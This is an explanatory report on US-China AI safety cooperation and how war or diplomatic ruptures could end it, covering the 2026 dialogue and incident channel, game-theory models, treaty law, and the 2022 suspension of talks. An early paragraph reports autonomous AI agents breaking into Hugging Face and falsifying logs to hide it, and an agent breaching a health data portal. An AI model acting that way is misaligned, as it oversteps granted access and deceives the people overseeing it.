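# Great-power war and the breakdown of international AI safety cooperation

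## What AI safety cooperation between rival states exists at the end of 2026

International cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI) safety covers all joint efforts by states to reduce the technology's dangers, through talks, shared testing, incident warnings, compliance checks and agreed limits. Such cooperation is rare and new between rivals. The most important case is the United States and China, which lead the world in AI and compete over it commercially and militarily.

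A rupture, meaning a sharp break in relations anywhere from a diplomatic freeze to open war, could cut off this cooperation just when an accident or a misread signal would do the most harm. No rupture has yet destroyed an AI agreement between great powers, so the evidence on what would happen comes mostly from neighbouring fields such as nuclear arms control, crisis hotlines and wartime science. As of late November 2026, rival states have built little AI safety cooperation, which limits how much a rupture could destroy.

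### Why competitors cooperate on AI dangers

Some dangers of AI threaten both rivals, whoever is ahead. Analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) included out-of-control AI and AI-fuelled terrorism among these dangers, though they disagreed about how likely a catastrophe is. In a text from October 2025, American and Chinese participants in a track-two dialogue (talks between people who do not formally represent their governments) agreed that AI poses systemic risks no single country can address alone (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2026).

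In 2026, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Autonomous agents are AI programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instruction. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. OpenAI said that a model had entered non-public parts of a Medicare statistics service in June, during internal training and evaluation, and that there was no evidence it had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

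Had the portal belonged to China instead of Australia, an American ally, officials in Beijing would have had to decide whether the cause was a malfunction or an American attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche made this point in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes him as saying it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Rival states can cooperate on this without being friends, because the country whose system has escaped wants its rival to believe that it was an accident, and the rival wants to know whether it was.

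Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both governments have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe but have also said AI is valuable for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Even a measure that slows both sides equally looks like a disadvantage to the side that thinks it is winning.

### What each form of cooperation does

Dialogue is the simplest form of cooperation. Officials tell each other what risks they see and what they are doing about them at home. It binds nobody, but each side can learn which accidents the other fears and whom to call about them. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told VOA that such a conversation was the most realistic short-term goal for Washington and Beijing.

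A red line is an act that states agree none of them will commit or allow. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, gave the UN Security Council the example of a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Because states can declare a red line without opening their laboratories to inspection, a declaration alone gives them no way to detect a breach.

Incident warning requires more preparation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government must first require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments must then agree on a threshold for notifying each other, he said, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, added that news of an incident involving nuclear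 command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

The threshold for a warning is hard to set. Triolo suggested that the trigger might be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the Australian one would call for a warning under Triolo's test but probably not under Chan's. A low threshold would also mean that each government regularly admits its companies' failures to its main rival.

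Joint testing can mean that states compare their methods for examining models before release or, in a stronger form, that one state's examiners test the other's models. The stronger form gives a competitor some access to the industry's most valuable products. Verification, the checking by technical or human means that a state is keeping an agreement, can extend further, to data centres, chip inventories and company records. States can also do some verification from outside with satellites and signals intelligence, which arms-control specialists call national technical means.

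Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, then building systems for governments to verify one another's commitments, and then a global alert system. The United States and China have gone straight to alerts and left out verification.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

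The current talks stem from a May 2026 meeting in Beijing, where US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to open a government dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. The two governments had little earlier cooperation on AI to build on. They had held one round of AI talks in May 2024, which produced no joint statement or project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Later that year, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

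The first round under the new arrangement took place in New York in September, days before Xi's state visit to Washington. *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, in the Chinese financial outlet 华尔街见闻, reports a briefing by China's commerce ministry, which said that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the round within the two countries' existing trade consultation mechanism. The officials who negotiate tariffs would therefore also discuss a runaway AI system, and a collapse of the trade talks could end the AI dialogue too.

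At the summit the two presidents endorsed the dialogue and agreed to add an incident channel, a standing line for each government to warn the other of a dangerous AI event. The Chinese release, in Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), calls the forum the "China-US AI dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House fact sheet calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and states that both sides agreed to use Trump's preferred term. Both accounts include an exchange on risks and benefits, another round by November, and the incident channel. The two militaries separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

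Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump told NBC afterwards that both men thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), he also said that they "didn't get into the definition", so the phrase does not yet commit either side to any particular act. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain always under human control.

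The most specific result came a day later and was only stated orally. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview, covered in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he also described a narrower agreement that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. The broad version would apply to a drone choosing its target, while the narrow one might be satisfied by a general who approves a campaign and leaves the rest to software. VOA found that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, so there is no text to settle which version the presidents meant.

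The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both governments had confirmed the November round for the 27th, again under the trade mechanism. The report was published before the meeting, so it doesn't establish whether the delegations met. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What is missing

The incident channel is still mostly an agreement to set one up. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes noted that public statements did not say who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert. The last gap may be the most serious. A warning that an AI system has entered a rival's power grid helps only if the recipient knows what the sender will do next and whether its own engineers can shut the system down without appearing to retaliate.

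Joint testing is only an American expectation. In a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for pre-release testing of advanced models. China's public summary did not include this. The September accounts also mention no inspections and no penalty for a government that stays silent about an accident.

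The missing definitions would matter most in wartime. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that China's People's Liberation Army wants AI so it can decide faster than its adversaries. He argued that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. A spoken understanding about "major" actions would give them very little guidance.

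### The wider bodies and who sits in them

Besides their bilateral talks, the United States and China take part in some of the same multilateral bodies, but not all. National AI safety and security institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, formed an international network in November 2024 with the United States, but not China, as a founding member. The International AI Safety Report, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, surveys the scientific evidence. Its first edition, in January 2025, had an advisory panel with nominees from both countries, but the United States did not back the second, in February 2026. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chaired, has American and Chinese members who serve in a personal capacity, although the United States voted against the panel's appointment.

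In July 2026 China launched its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries. Roytburg notes that none of them is a major Western democracy. This division is awkward for safety because the bodies that include both Americans and Chinese assess evidence and write reports, while the AI safety institutes, which have the practical skill to examine a dangerous model, belong to a network that China did not join at its founding.

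### What each side wants, and how far it may go

Beijing says the two leading AI powers have a duty to hold the dialogue, and that they should promote the technology and improve its governance together. It also wants American chips, and Roytburg lists looser export controls among Xi's top requests in September. Pakistan, a founding member of the Chinese-led organisation, warned the Security Council against denying countries technology in the name of safety.

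Washington wants protection from accidents and misunderstandings while keeping its lead, a position that allows for a hotline but leaves very little room for inspections. In May, Bessent sought only a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. By November he was speaking of shared risks in general, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026) also quotes him calling the American laboratories' lead "our best protection" against foreign systems. Trump was blunter after the September summit, telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China while ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

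Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He argues that the United States leads but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has a reason to settle. Chan is more hopeful about the American lead because Trump's confidence gives the president leeway to approve talks, but he also calls an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Sisson doesn't expect a breakthrough either, though she thinks even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones.

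Events in November fit McGuire's view more than they contradict it. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese firms' remote access to advanced chips. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, but three days later the presidents still met and promised more cooperation on AI. The talks can evidently survive a dispute over exports while both leaders want calm, but a blockade or a shooting war would be a much harder test. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful when tensions rise, if the two sides can protect the sensitive information that passes through it.

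This section covers the forms of cooperation in order of how much access and trust they need, starting with the least. Verification comes last because it needs the most access, even though its purpose is to let states check each other's claims instead of trusting them.

| Form | What a state opens to its rival | Trust it needs | US and China, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Its view of the risks | Very little | One round in September; the next due on 27 November |
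| Red line without checks | Nothing beyond the promise | Belief that the rival will keep its word | Spoken understanding on humans in military decisions |
| Incident warning | News of its own failures | Belief that warnings are honest and that the rival will not exploit them | Agreed in principle; no public staffing or threshold |
| Joint testing | Its methods, and in the strong version its models | Confidence that testers will not copy what they see | An American hope of exchanging methods |
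| Verification | Sites, hardware and records | Little faith in promises, but confidence that inspectors are not spies | None |

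## Why war ends some agreements and spares others: theory, law and statistics

No court can force the United States or China to keep an AI agreement. Each government will keep one only while it expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it, and war changes that calculation for both sides at once.

### Cooperation between rivals as a repeated game

Game theorists usually study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. For AI, defecting could mean secretly dropping an agreed safety precaution to get ahead. In the standard example, each side gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one side defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 point each instead of the 3 they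 would have got by cooperating.

Cooperation becomes possible when the same two players meet repeatedly. Suppose each side permanently stops cooperating after its rival defects once. Whether this threat works depends on how much the players care about the future, which the discount factor, δ, measures. At δ = 0.5, a point in the next round is worth half a point now, and at δ close to 1 it is worth almost a full point.

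A side that always cooperates gets 3 points every round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A side that defects gets 5 points once and 1 point in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating pays as long as

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. Dividing the immediate gain from cheating (5 − 3 = 2) by the drop from the cheat's payoff to the payoff under retaliation (5 − 1 = 4) gives the same threshold.

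Enemies also count each other's losses as gains. To include this, let each side subtract a share k of the rival's points from its own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 3 − 3k and mutual defection 1 − k. Cheating a rival who cooperates is still worth 5, because the rival gets 0 and there is nothing to subtract. The threshold becomes

(5 − (3 − 3k)) / (5 − (1 − k)) = (2 + 3k)/(4 + k).

This is 0.5 at k = 0, about 0.78 at k = 0.5 and 1 at k = 1, where no side that prefers a gain today to the same gain tomorrow will cooperate. Hostility has this effect because it reduces the value of what the two sides build together but not the value of cheating.

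War also lowers δ, because a government that doubts an agreement will last gives less weight to its future benefits. Two governments at k = 0.5 that value next year at 95% of this year have a discount factor above the 0.78 they need to keep cooperating. If they come to think there is a one-in-five chance each year that the war will end the agreement even if neither cheats, their effective discount factor falls to 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, and cheating becomes the better choice.

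### When a catastrophe would hit both sides

These payoffs leave out the main reason for AI safety cooperation, which is to prevent a disaster that would harm both sides. Suppose that whenever either side drops its precautions, the risk of disaster lowers each side's expected payoff by L points per round. Each side loses L but values the rival's loss at kL, so its net loss is only (1 − k)L. The threshold becomes (2 + 3k − (1 − k)L)/(4 + k).

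With L = 2, competitors at k = 0 gain nothing from cheating even once, and the half-hostile pair at k = 0.5 needs a discount factor of about 0.56 instead of 0.78 to sustain cooperation. Once L reaches 7, neither side of the half-hostile pair gains by cheating a rival that cooperates. Both sides could still end up defecting, because a side that expects its rival to be careless gains nothing by being careful alone. At that point each government mainly needs evidence that the other is taking precautions.

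At k = 1 the threshold stays at 1 however large L is, because a pure rival treats a disaster that hits both sides equally as a draw. This describes real governments poorly. They want their own state to survive, and no amount of damage to the enemy makes up for losing it. They also worry about other countries. If the United States and China wrecked each other's power grids equally, both would fall behind everyone else. In a war, k may well approach 1 for trade or prestige while staying much lower for losses that threaten a state's existence.

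The result also depends on what each government believes. If a government at k = 0.5 expects the rival to suffer twice as much as it does, the two losses cancel and the danger gives it no reason to cooperate. A government that thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely faces the original game, with L close to zero.

### Other ways war ends agreements

War can also end agreements that both sides would still gain from keeping. Cancelling talks is one of the easiest ways to punish a rival, because a government can do it quickly, publicly and without using force. The US-China AI dialogue is especially exposed to this because it is part of the trade consultations. Leaders may also look weak at home if they send officials to meet the enemy while soldiers are dying, even if the meeting is about preventing an accident.

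Sanctions can also stop cooperation without anyone intending it. A broad ban on dealings with an enemy state may make it illegal to pay a joint institute, export a monitoring device or host a visiting engineer, unless lawmakers write in an exception.

War can also end an agreement without anyone opposing it, by cutting off travel and money. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni 2018) describes a body founded in 1902 to standardise the names of drugs. It had only nine members when the First World War broke out, and its work soon stopped as travel became difficult and funding fell.

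Losing access also makes cheating more attractive. If a side takes two rounds to notice a defection, the cheater collects 5 points twice before retaliation starts. In the original game, cooperation then requires δ² ≥ 0.5, so the minimum δ rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. For the half-hostile pair, it rises from 0.78 to 0.88.

Finally, information that reassures a rival in peacetime can help it choose targets in wartime. The Second World War soon ended the European Commission for the Danube, which regulated shipping on the river. Germany declared the commission dissolved in August 1940 and remarked that this ended "a valuable source of information for the Allies" about the region's economy (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni 2020, *What kills international organisations?*). Russia made a similar complaint about inspections when it suspended New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in 2023.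 An AI agreement that required states to report the location and power use of their data centres would raise the same concern.

### What the law allows

Most of the law on ending treaties is in the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. Under article 60, a state may suspend or end a two-party treaty if the other side commits a material breach, meaning that it repudiates the treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision essential to its purpose. If the treaty has more than two parties, a state specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender, but all the other parties must agree to end it for everyone.

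Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. A state can't rely on a change that results from its own breach of an obligation to another party. So a government that launches an illegal invasion should not be able to cite the war as a reason to leave its treaties with the victim.

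Neither article deals with war, and article 73 expressly leaves open any question that arises from the outbreak of hostilities. The International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that drafts and clarifies international law, began work on this gap in 2004. In 2011 it adopted 18 draft articles and an annex, as Lucius Caflisch, its special rapporteur on the subject, explains in *Articles on the Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties*.

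The central rule in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties, with commentaries* (2011) is that an armed conflict does not automatically end or suspend treaties, either between the warring states or between them and others. If a treaty has its own provisions for wartime, those apply. Otherwise lawyers interpret the treaty and look at factors such as its subject, its purpose, the number of parties and the scale and length of the war. The annex lists kinds of treaty whose subject implies that they continue, including those on the laws of war, boundaries, human rights, the environment, international watercourses and the founding of international organisations, but not those on arms control.

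Under the draft articles, a state exercising its right of self-defence may suspend a treaty to the extent that the treaty is incompatible with that right. An aggressor may not suspend or end a treaty if it would benefit from doing so. A state at war that wants to suspend or leave a treaty must normally notify the other parties, who can object.

These rules would give the present US-China arrangements very little protection. The articles cover only written agreements governed by international law, so they exclude the spoken understanding on humans in military decisions that Bessent described in November. They apply to armed conflict, which between states means a resort to armed force, so they would not cover a diplomatic freeze. The charter of China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is more likely to be protected, because the annex includes treaties that found international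 organisations.

The articles are also still a draft. The United Nations' *Effects of armed conflicts on treaties*, a page last updated in July 2015, lists no treaty based on them. Governments can follow them, and many of the rules may reflect existing custom, but states have not bound themselves to the text. The annex lists international watercourses, yet Germany easily shut down the Danube commission. The law probably helps most after a war, since two states whose treaty was only suspended can resume it without negotiating a new one.

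### How international organisations have fared

Iraq and Iran sat next to each other in UN meetings throughout their war in the 1980s. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni collected data to find out how typical such cases are, covering 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 that had at least three member states, a permanent secretariat or headquarters, and regular meetings. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist, at an average age of 23 years.

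She used a proportional hazards model, which estimates how each feature of an organisation raises or lowers its risk of ending at any given time. Organisations with more members had a lower risk, as did those with a technical or scientific purpose. She warns that causation may run the other way for size, since effective organisations also attract members.

In her later article, she compared periods of upheaval with calmer ones. The table shows the share of organisations that ended in each of five of these periods.

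| Period | Non-technical organisations | Technical organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 1914–1923 (First World War and aftermath) | 46% | 11% |
| 1929–1938 (Great Depression) | 24% | 29% |
| 1939–1949 (Second World War and aftermath) | 38% | 16% |
| 1956–1967 (decolonisation) | 19% | 19% |
| 1968–1978 (relative calm) | 12% | 6% |

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni offers two explanations for why technical bodies were more likely to survive the world wars. First, states at war still need postal services and common measures, and leaving a shared standard is expensive once they have built their own systems around it. Second, technical work tends to have less effect on the balance of power. Young and small organisations did badly. Of those under ten years old, 55% ended between 1939 and 1949. Of those with fewer than ten members, 40% ended, compared with 15% of those with more than twenty.

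The percentages are based on small numbers. Only 47 organisations existed on the eve of the First World War, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni calls her breakdown of that group by function "hardly reliable" on its own. Technical bodies also lost their survival advantage during decolonisation. Several of those that ended then had linked colonial powers with their former colonies, and she suggests that the new states may have seen them as tools of foreign influence. AI testing could similarly stop being treated as technical if one side came to see it as a means of spying or of slowing down a rival.

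Survival rates also depend on how survival is defined. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni treats an organisation as ended through disuse only after more than ten years without activity, so a body could do nothing for the whole of the Second World War and still count as a survivor. The international conference on railway standards formally survived the First World War, but France and Germany were fighting for control of it and it was practically deadlocked from 1914. Six years of inactivity is tolerable for a standards body, but it would mean that an incident channel had failed at its only job.

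Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, found by contrast that fighting between members in a given year had no statistically significant effect on an organisation's risk of ending. Their sample covered 150 organisations from 1815 to 2014, of which 36 ended outright, 16 were replaced by a successor and 9 became part of another body. The clearest factor was the size of the secretariat. Organisations with more than 50 permanent staff had roughly a quarter of the risk of smaller ones. Clauses on withdrawal and amendment, which negotiators include to help an agreement adapt to shocks, made no significant difference.

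The two findings on war conflict less than they seem to. Debre and Dijkstra counted fighting between any two members, which need not affect the rest of a large organisation, while Eilstrup-Sangiovanni studied upheavals that changed which states were powerful. The estimate for war in the sample of 150 is also very imprecise, with a margin of error ranging from cutting the risk by about two thirds to nearly doubling it.

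The result on staff needs caution too. Debre and Dijkstra classed an organisation as small when the literature gave no sign of a large staff. Because records are poorest for organisations that no longer exist, this may exaggerate the advantage of big secretariats. They also acknowledge that organisations may be strong because powerful states have invested in them.

None of these studies covers an arrangement like the US-China AI dialogue, which has two parties and no secretariat. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, which covers withdrawals from 1815 to 2014, finds that one departure can be inconsequential but that several raise the risk of an organisation ending. The dialogue would end if either party left, but it would take few resources to restart.

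Even when larger bodies do end, other institutions often take over some of their legal framework or assets. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra et al., 2023) found this in 21 of the 26 closed major organisations it examined. A successor that opens after a war is of little use during it, but the experience and records of a joint AI testing body might still be worth preserving.

### The selection problem

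All these figures come from agreements that states chose to make, and states may mostly sign the ones they expect to keep. Suppose that of 100 possible agreements, 50 are easy to keep and would each have a 90% chance of surviving a war, while the other 50 are hard and would each have a 20% chance. If states sign all the easy ones but only ten of the hard ones, about 47 of the 60 signed agreements will survive, or 78%. That figure would greatly overestimate a new, hard agreement's chance of survival.

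Low stakes could explain much of why technical agreements survive war more often than others. Bodies that standardise weights or postal rates barely constrain a state's military power, so their survival may not be evidence that they were well designed. The US-China arrangements have also required little so far, since neither side has opened a laboratory to inspection or accepted a limit on its AI companies. If the dialogue survived a crisis over Taiwan, that would be weak evidence that an inspection agreement could do the same.

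Selection can also work in the other direction when the victors of one war impose an agreement on the losers. Germany said in 1936 that it was leaving the river commissions because the Versailles terms had been dictated to it. It had never chosen those terms, so its membership was not evidence that it intended to comply with them.

Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing agreements that states made for similar reasons. The Rhine and Danube commissions both came out of peace settlements, kept a major river open to trade and had unusually strong powers of their own. Germany withdrew from both on the same day. After the war the western Allies controlled the Rhine, and its commission resumed work and still operates. The Soviet Union controlled the votes of all but one of the states along the Danube, rejected western proposals to restore the old regime, and set up a new one without the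 western powers. In this pair, control of the river after the war mattered more than the design of the commissions.

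## The dialogues China suspended over Taiwan, and how they came back

In August 2022 China cancelled or suspended eight forms of contact with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, the self-ruled island that Beijing claims as its territory. At least five of the eight resumed over the next two years. This episode is the closest evidence available on how a rupture would affect AI talks, because it involved the same two governments and a dispute that could flare up again.

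### What China cut in August 2022

China published its list on 5 August in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). It cancelled three military channels:

- calls between theatre commanders, the senior officers who run each side's operations in the region
- the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, a yearly meeting of defence officials
- meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, where naval and air officers discuss how to avoid accidents

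It also suspended climate talks, counternarcotics work, the return of illegal immigrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, and cooperation against transnational crime.

The list did not include trade, and Beijing did not rule out contact between the two presidents, who met three months later. Some of the military channels were already inactive. The defence policy talks had last met in September 2021, according to the US Department of Defense (2024), and the maritime group in December 2021. China therefore cancelled future meetings more than it interrupted current ones. But Chinese forces were exercising around Taiwan that week, which gave officers on both sides more reason than usual to talk.

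### How the channels came back

The table counts the months from China's announcement to the first meeting or call, or to the presidents' announcement in the case of counternarcotics.

| Channel | Cut | Resumed | Months between | What brought it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate talks | 5 August 2022 | Mid-November 2022 | 3 | Bali summit, November 2022 |
| Counternarcotics | 5 August 2022 | 15 November 2023 | 15 | Woodside summit, November 2023 |
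| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | 5 August 2022 | 8 January 2024 | 17 | Woodside summit |
| Maritime safety meetings | 5 August 2022 | 3 April 2024 | 20 | Woodside summit |
| Theatre commanders' calls | 5 August 2022 | September 2024 | 25 | Woodside summit |
| Migrant returns, legal assistance, transnational crime | 5 August 2022 | No date given at Woodside | – | – |

The climate talks had never stopped completely. John Kerry, the US climate envoy, and his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, kept talking informally, without agendas, notes or decisions, according to Climate Home News' *Biden and Xi unshackle Cop27 climate teams to formalise talks*. E&E News' *Biden's thaw with China could shape the climate talks* reports that Kerry said only Presidents Biden and Xi could restart the formal talks. The two presidents met in Bali on 14 November 2022, during the UN climate conference in Egypt.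 CNN (2022) reported two days later that Kerry had confirmed the restart. On the day the presidents met, Byford Tsang, an analyst at the think tank E3G, noted that nobody had officially announced an end to the suspension. Beijing could therefore resume the talks without withdrawing its protest.

The military channels took much longer to reopen. In February 2023 an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington called it a surveillance craft, and Beijing called it a civilian airship that had blown off course. The Pentagon said China declined its request for a call between the two defence ministers. The US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, had already postponed a trip to Beijing over the balloon, so Washington was also protesting by delaying a meeting.

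The balloon is a useful parallel for an AI incident. It entered US airspace in 2023, China said this was an accident, and the US government didn't believe it. The two countries' defence ministers did not speak at the height of the dispute. An AI agent that broke into foreign computer networks would cause the same argument over whether it was an accident.

Biden and Xi met again in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. Three Biden cabinet members had travelled to Beijing in the preceding months, according to Axios' *Biden and China's Xi agree to resume military-to-military communications* (2023). According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders welcomed the return of counternarcotics cooperation and all three military channels. The readout does not mention migrant returns, legal assistance or wider work on transnational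 crime. This omission is weak evidence that they stayed suspended, since the climate talks had restarted without a formal announcement.

Officials did not resume contact immediately after the summit. The defence policy talks met at the Pentagon eight weeks later. The maritime group met in Honolulu after 20 weeks, according to US Indo-Pacific Command's *U.S. Indo-Pacific Command representatives meet with Chinese counterparts* (2024), and the theatre commanders did not speak for about ten months. If China suspended an AI incident channel and it recovered at the pace of the military lines, it would be out of use for one and a half to two years. AI companies would release several generations of models in that time.

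Every suspended dialogue known to have restarted did so only after the two presidents met. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times, in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, that frequent summits become valuable when they build enough institutional capacity to reduce the need for presidents to intervene in every dispute. From 2022 to 2024, the two countries were far from having that capacity.

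### Beijing's reasons and Washington's objections

China's foreign ministry justified the August 2022 measures on grounds of sovereignty, saying Pelosi was "seriously interfering in China's internal affairs" (DW, *China imposes sanctions on Nancy Pelosi after Taiwan visit*, 2022). When American officials suggested that China had overreacted, the ministry replied that its moves were justified and not excessive (Wang, *China cancels range of US exchanges after slapping sanctions on Pelosi*, 2022).

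Washington objected mainly that the suspension was dangerous. According to Breaking Defense (2024), Pentagon officials feared that a miscommunication could lead to conflict while Beijing was boycotting military discussions. Beijing treated talks as dependent on political trust, while Washington thought they were most necessary when trust was low.

The dispute over Taiwan also interrupted talks on nuclear weapons. American and Chinese officials had held consultations on arms control and non-proliferation in Washington on 6 November 2023. On 17 July 2024 Lin Jian, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, said China would hold off on a new round because US arms sales to Taiwan and other American actions had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere", according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*. He said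 China would keep communicating on international arms control, but the United States had to respect China's "core interests" first.

The United States had approved four arms packages for Taiwan since the November consultations, according to *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024). The packages included aircraft parts, drones and loitering munitions (weapons that circle an area before attacking a target), and were worth about $1.04 billion in total, although approvals do not always lead to contracts. Congress had also provided $2 billion to finance arms for Taiwan. Matthew Miller, the State Department's spokesman, responded that China's decision "undermines strategic stability" and made an arms race more likely.

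Kulacki (2024), of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, doubts in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why* that arms sales were the only reason, and points to two disappointing meetings. In Washington, the Americans wanted to know more about China's nuclear forces, and a senior US official complained afterwards that they had learned nothing new. The Chinese apparently saw no sign that the United States would give up its policy of strategic competition. Four months later, former officials and scientists from both countries met in Shanghai for a track-two dialogue. A longtime Chinese participant said afterwards that he had "lost heart".

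Organisers passed the Chinese experts' views to senior officials, and Kulacki thinks it highly likely that those views contributed to the suspension. This is an inference, since Beijing has not published its deliberations, but it fits other evidence that the channel had nearly stalled already. In January 2024 a White House official was still urging China to respond to American ideas on reducing nuclear risks, according to the news report *China says halted nuclear arms talks with US*.

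### Does China cut the channels that cost it least?

One explanation for these choices is that cancelling talks signals Beijing's anger while doing China little harm. In 2022 the Chinese state newspaper Global Times quoted a commentator surnamed Xin who described a "relatively small impact on China", in an article reprinted by the Canadian party bulletin *In the News August 9*. Another scholar, Qi Kai, said the countermeasures were also meant to discourage politicians in other countries from following Pelosi's example. A state newspaper has an interest in presenting retaliation as painless, so these remarks are better evidence of the intended message than of the actual harm to China.

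The list itself supports the claim more strongly. It left out trade, where cuts would have hurt Chinese firms, and included two military forums that had not met for at least seven months. The arms control consultations that China stopped in 2024 had met once and produced no joint statement.

Beijing chose these dialogues partly because suspending them did China little harm, but suspending a channel that neither side valued would have put no pressure on Washington. It therefore included several that Washington particularly wanted. American officials needed Chinese help to stop the chemicals used to make fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, from reaching drug cartels, and the Pentagon wanted its military contacts back. Cutting those contacts was risky for China too, since a collision at sea would endanger both sides.

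Beijing was also more selective in 2024 than it would have been if it had simply suspended the dialogues it could most easily do without. It refused to discuss nuclear arms control but hosted defence policy talks in Beijing in September, according to US Indo-Pacific Command's *Readout of September 2024 U.S.-PRC Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2024). It also hosted maritime talks in Qingdao in November. It could have done without these talks just as easily. China may have kept them because it had only recently restored them, or because it now valued them more.

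An AI dialogue has much in common with the channels China has cut. It moves no money or goods, and the United States proposed the incident alerts (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). But Xi has publicly asked for closer coordination on AI risks, so if Beijing abandoned the dialogue, it would lose some credibility with the countries it wants to lead on AI governance.

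### The AI talks that lapsed

The first talks on AI between the American and Chinese governments also came out of the Woodside summit, where Biden and Xi affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions on its AI industry. The two governments never held a second round.

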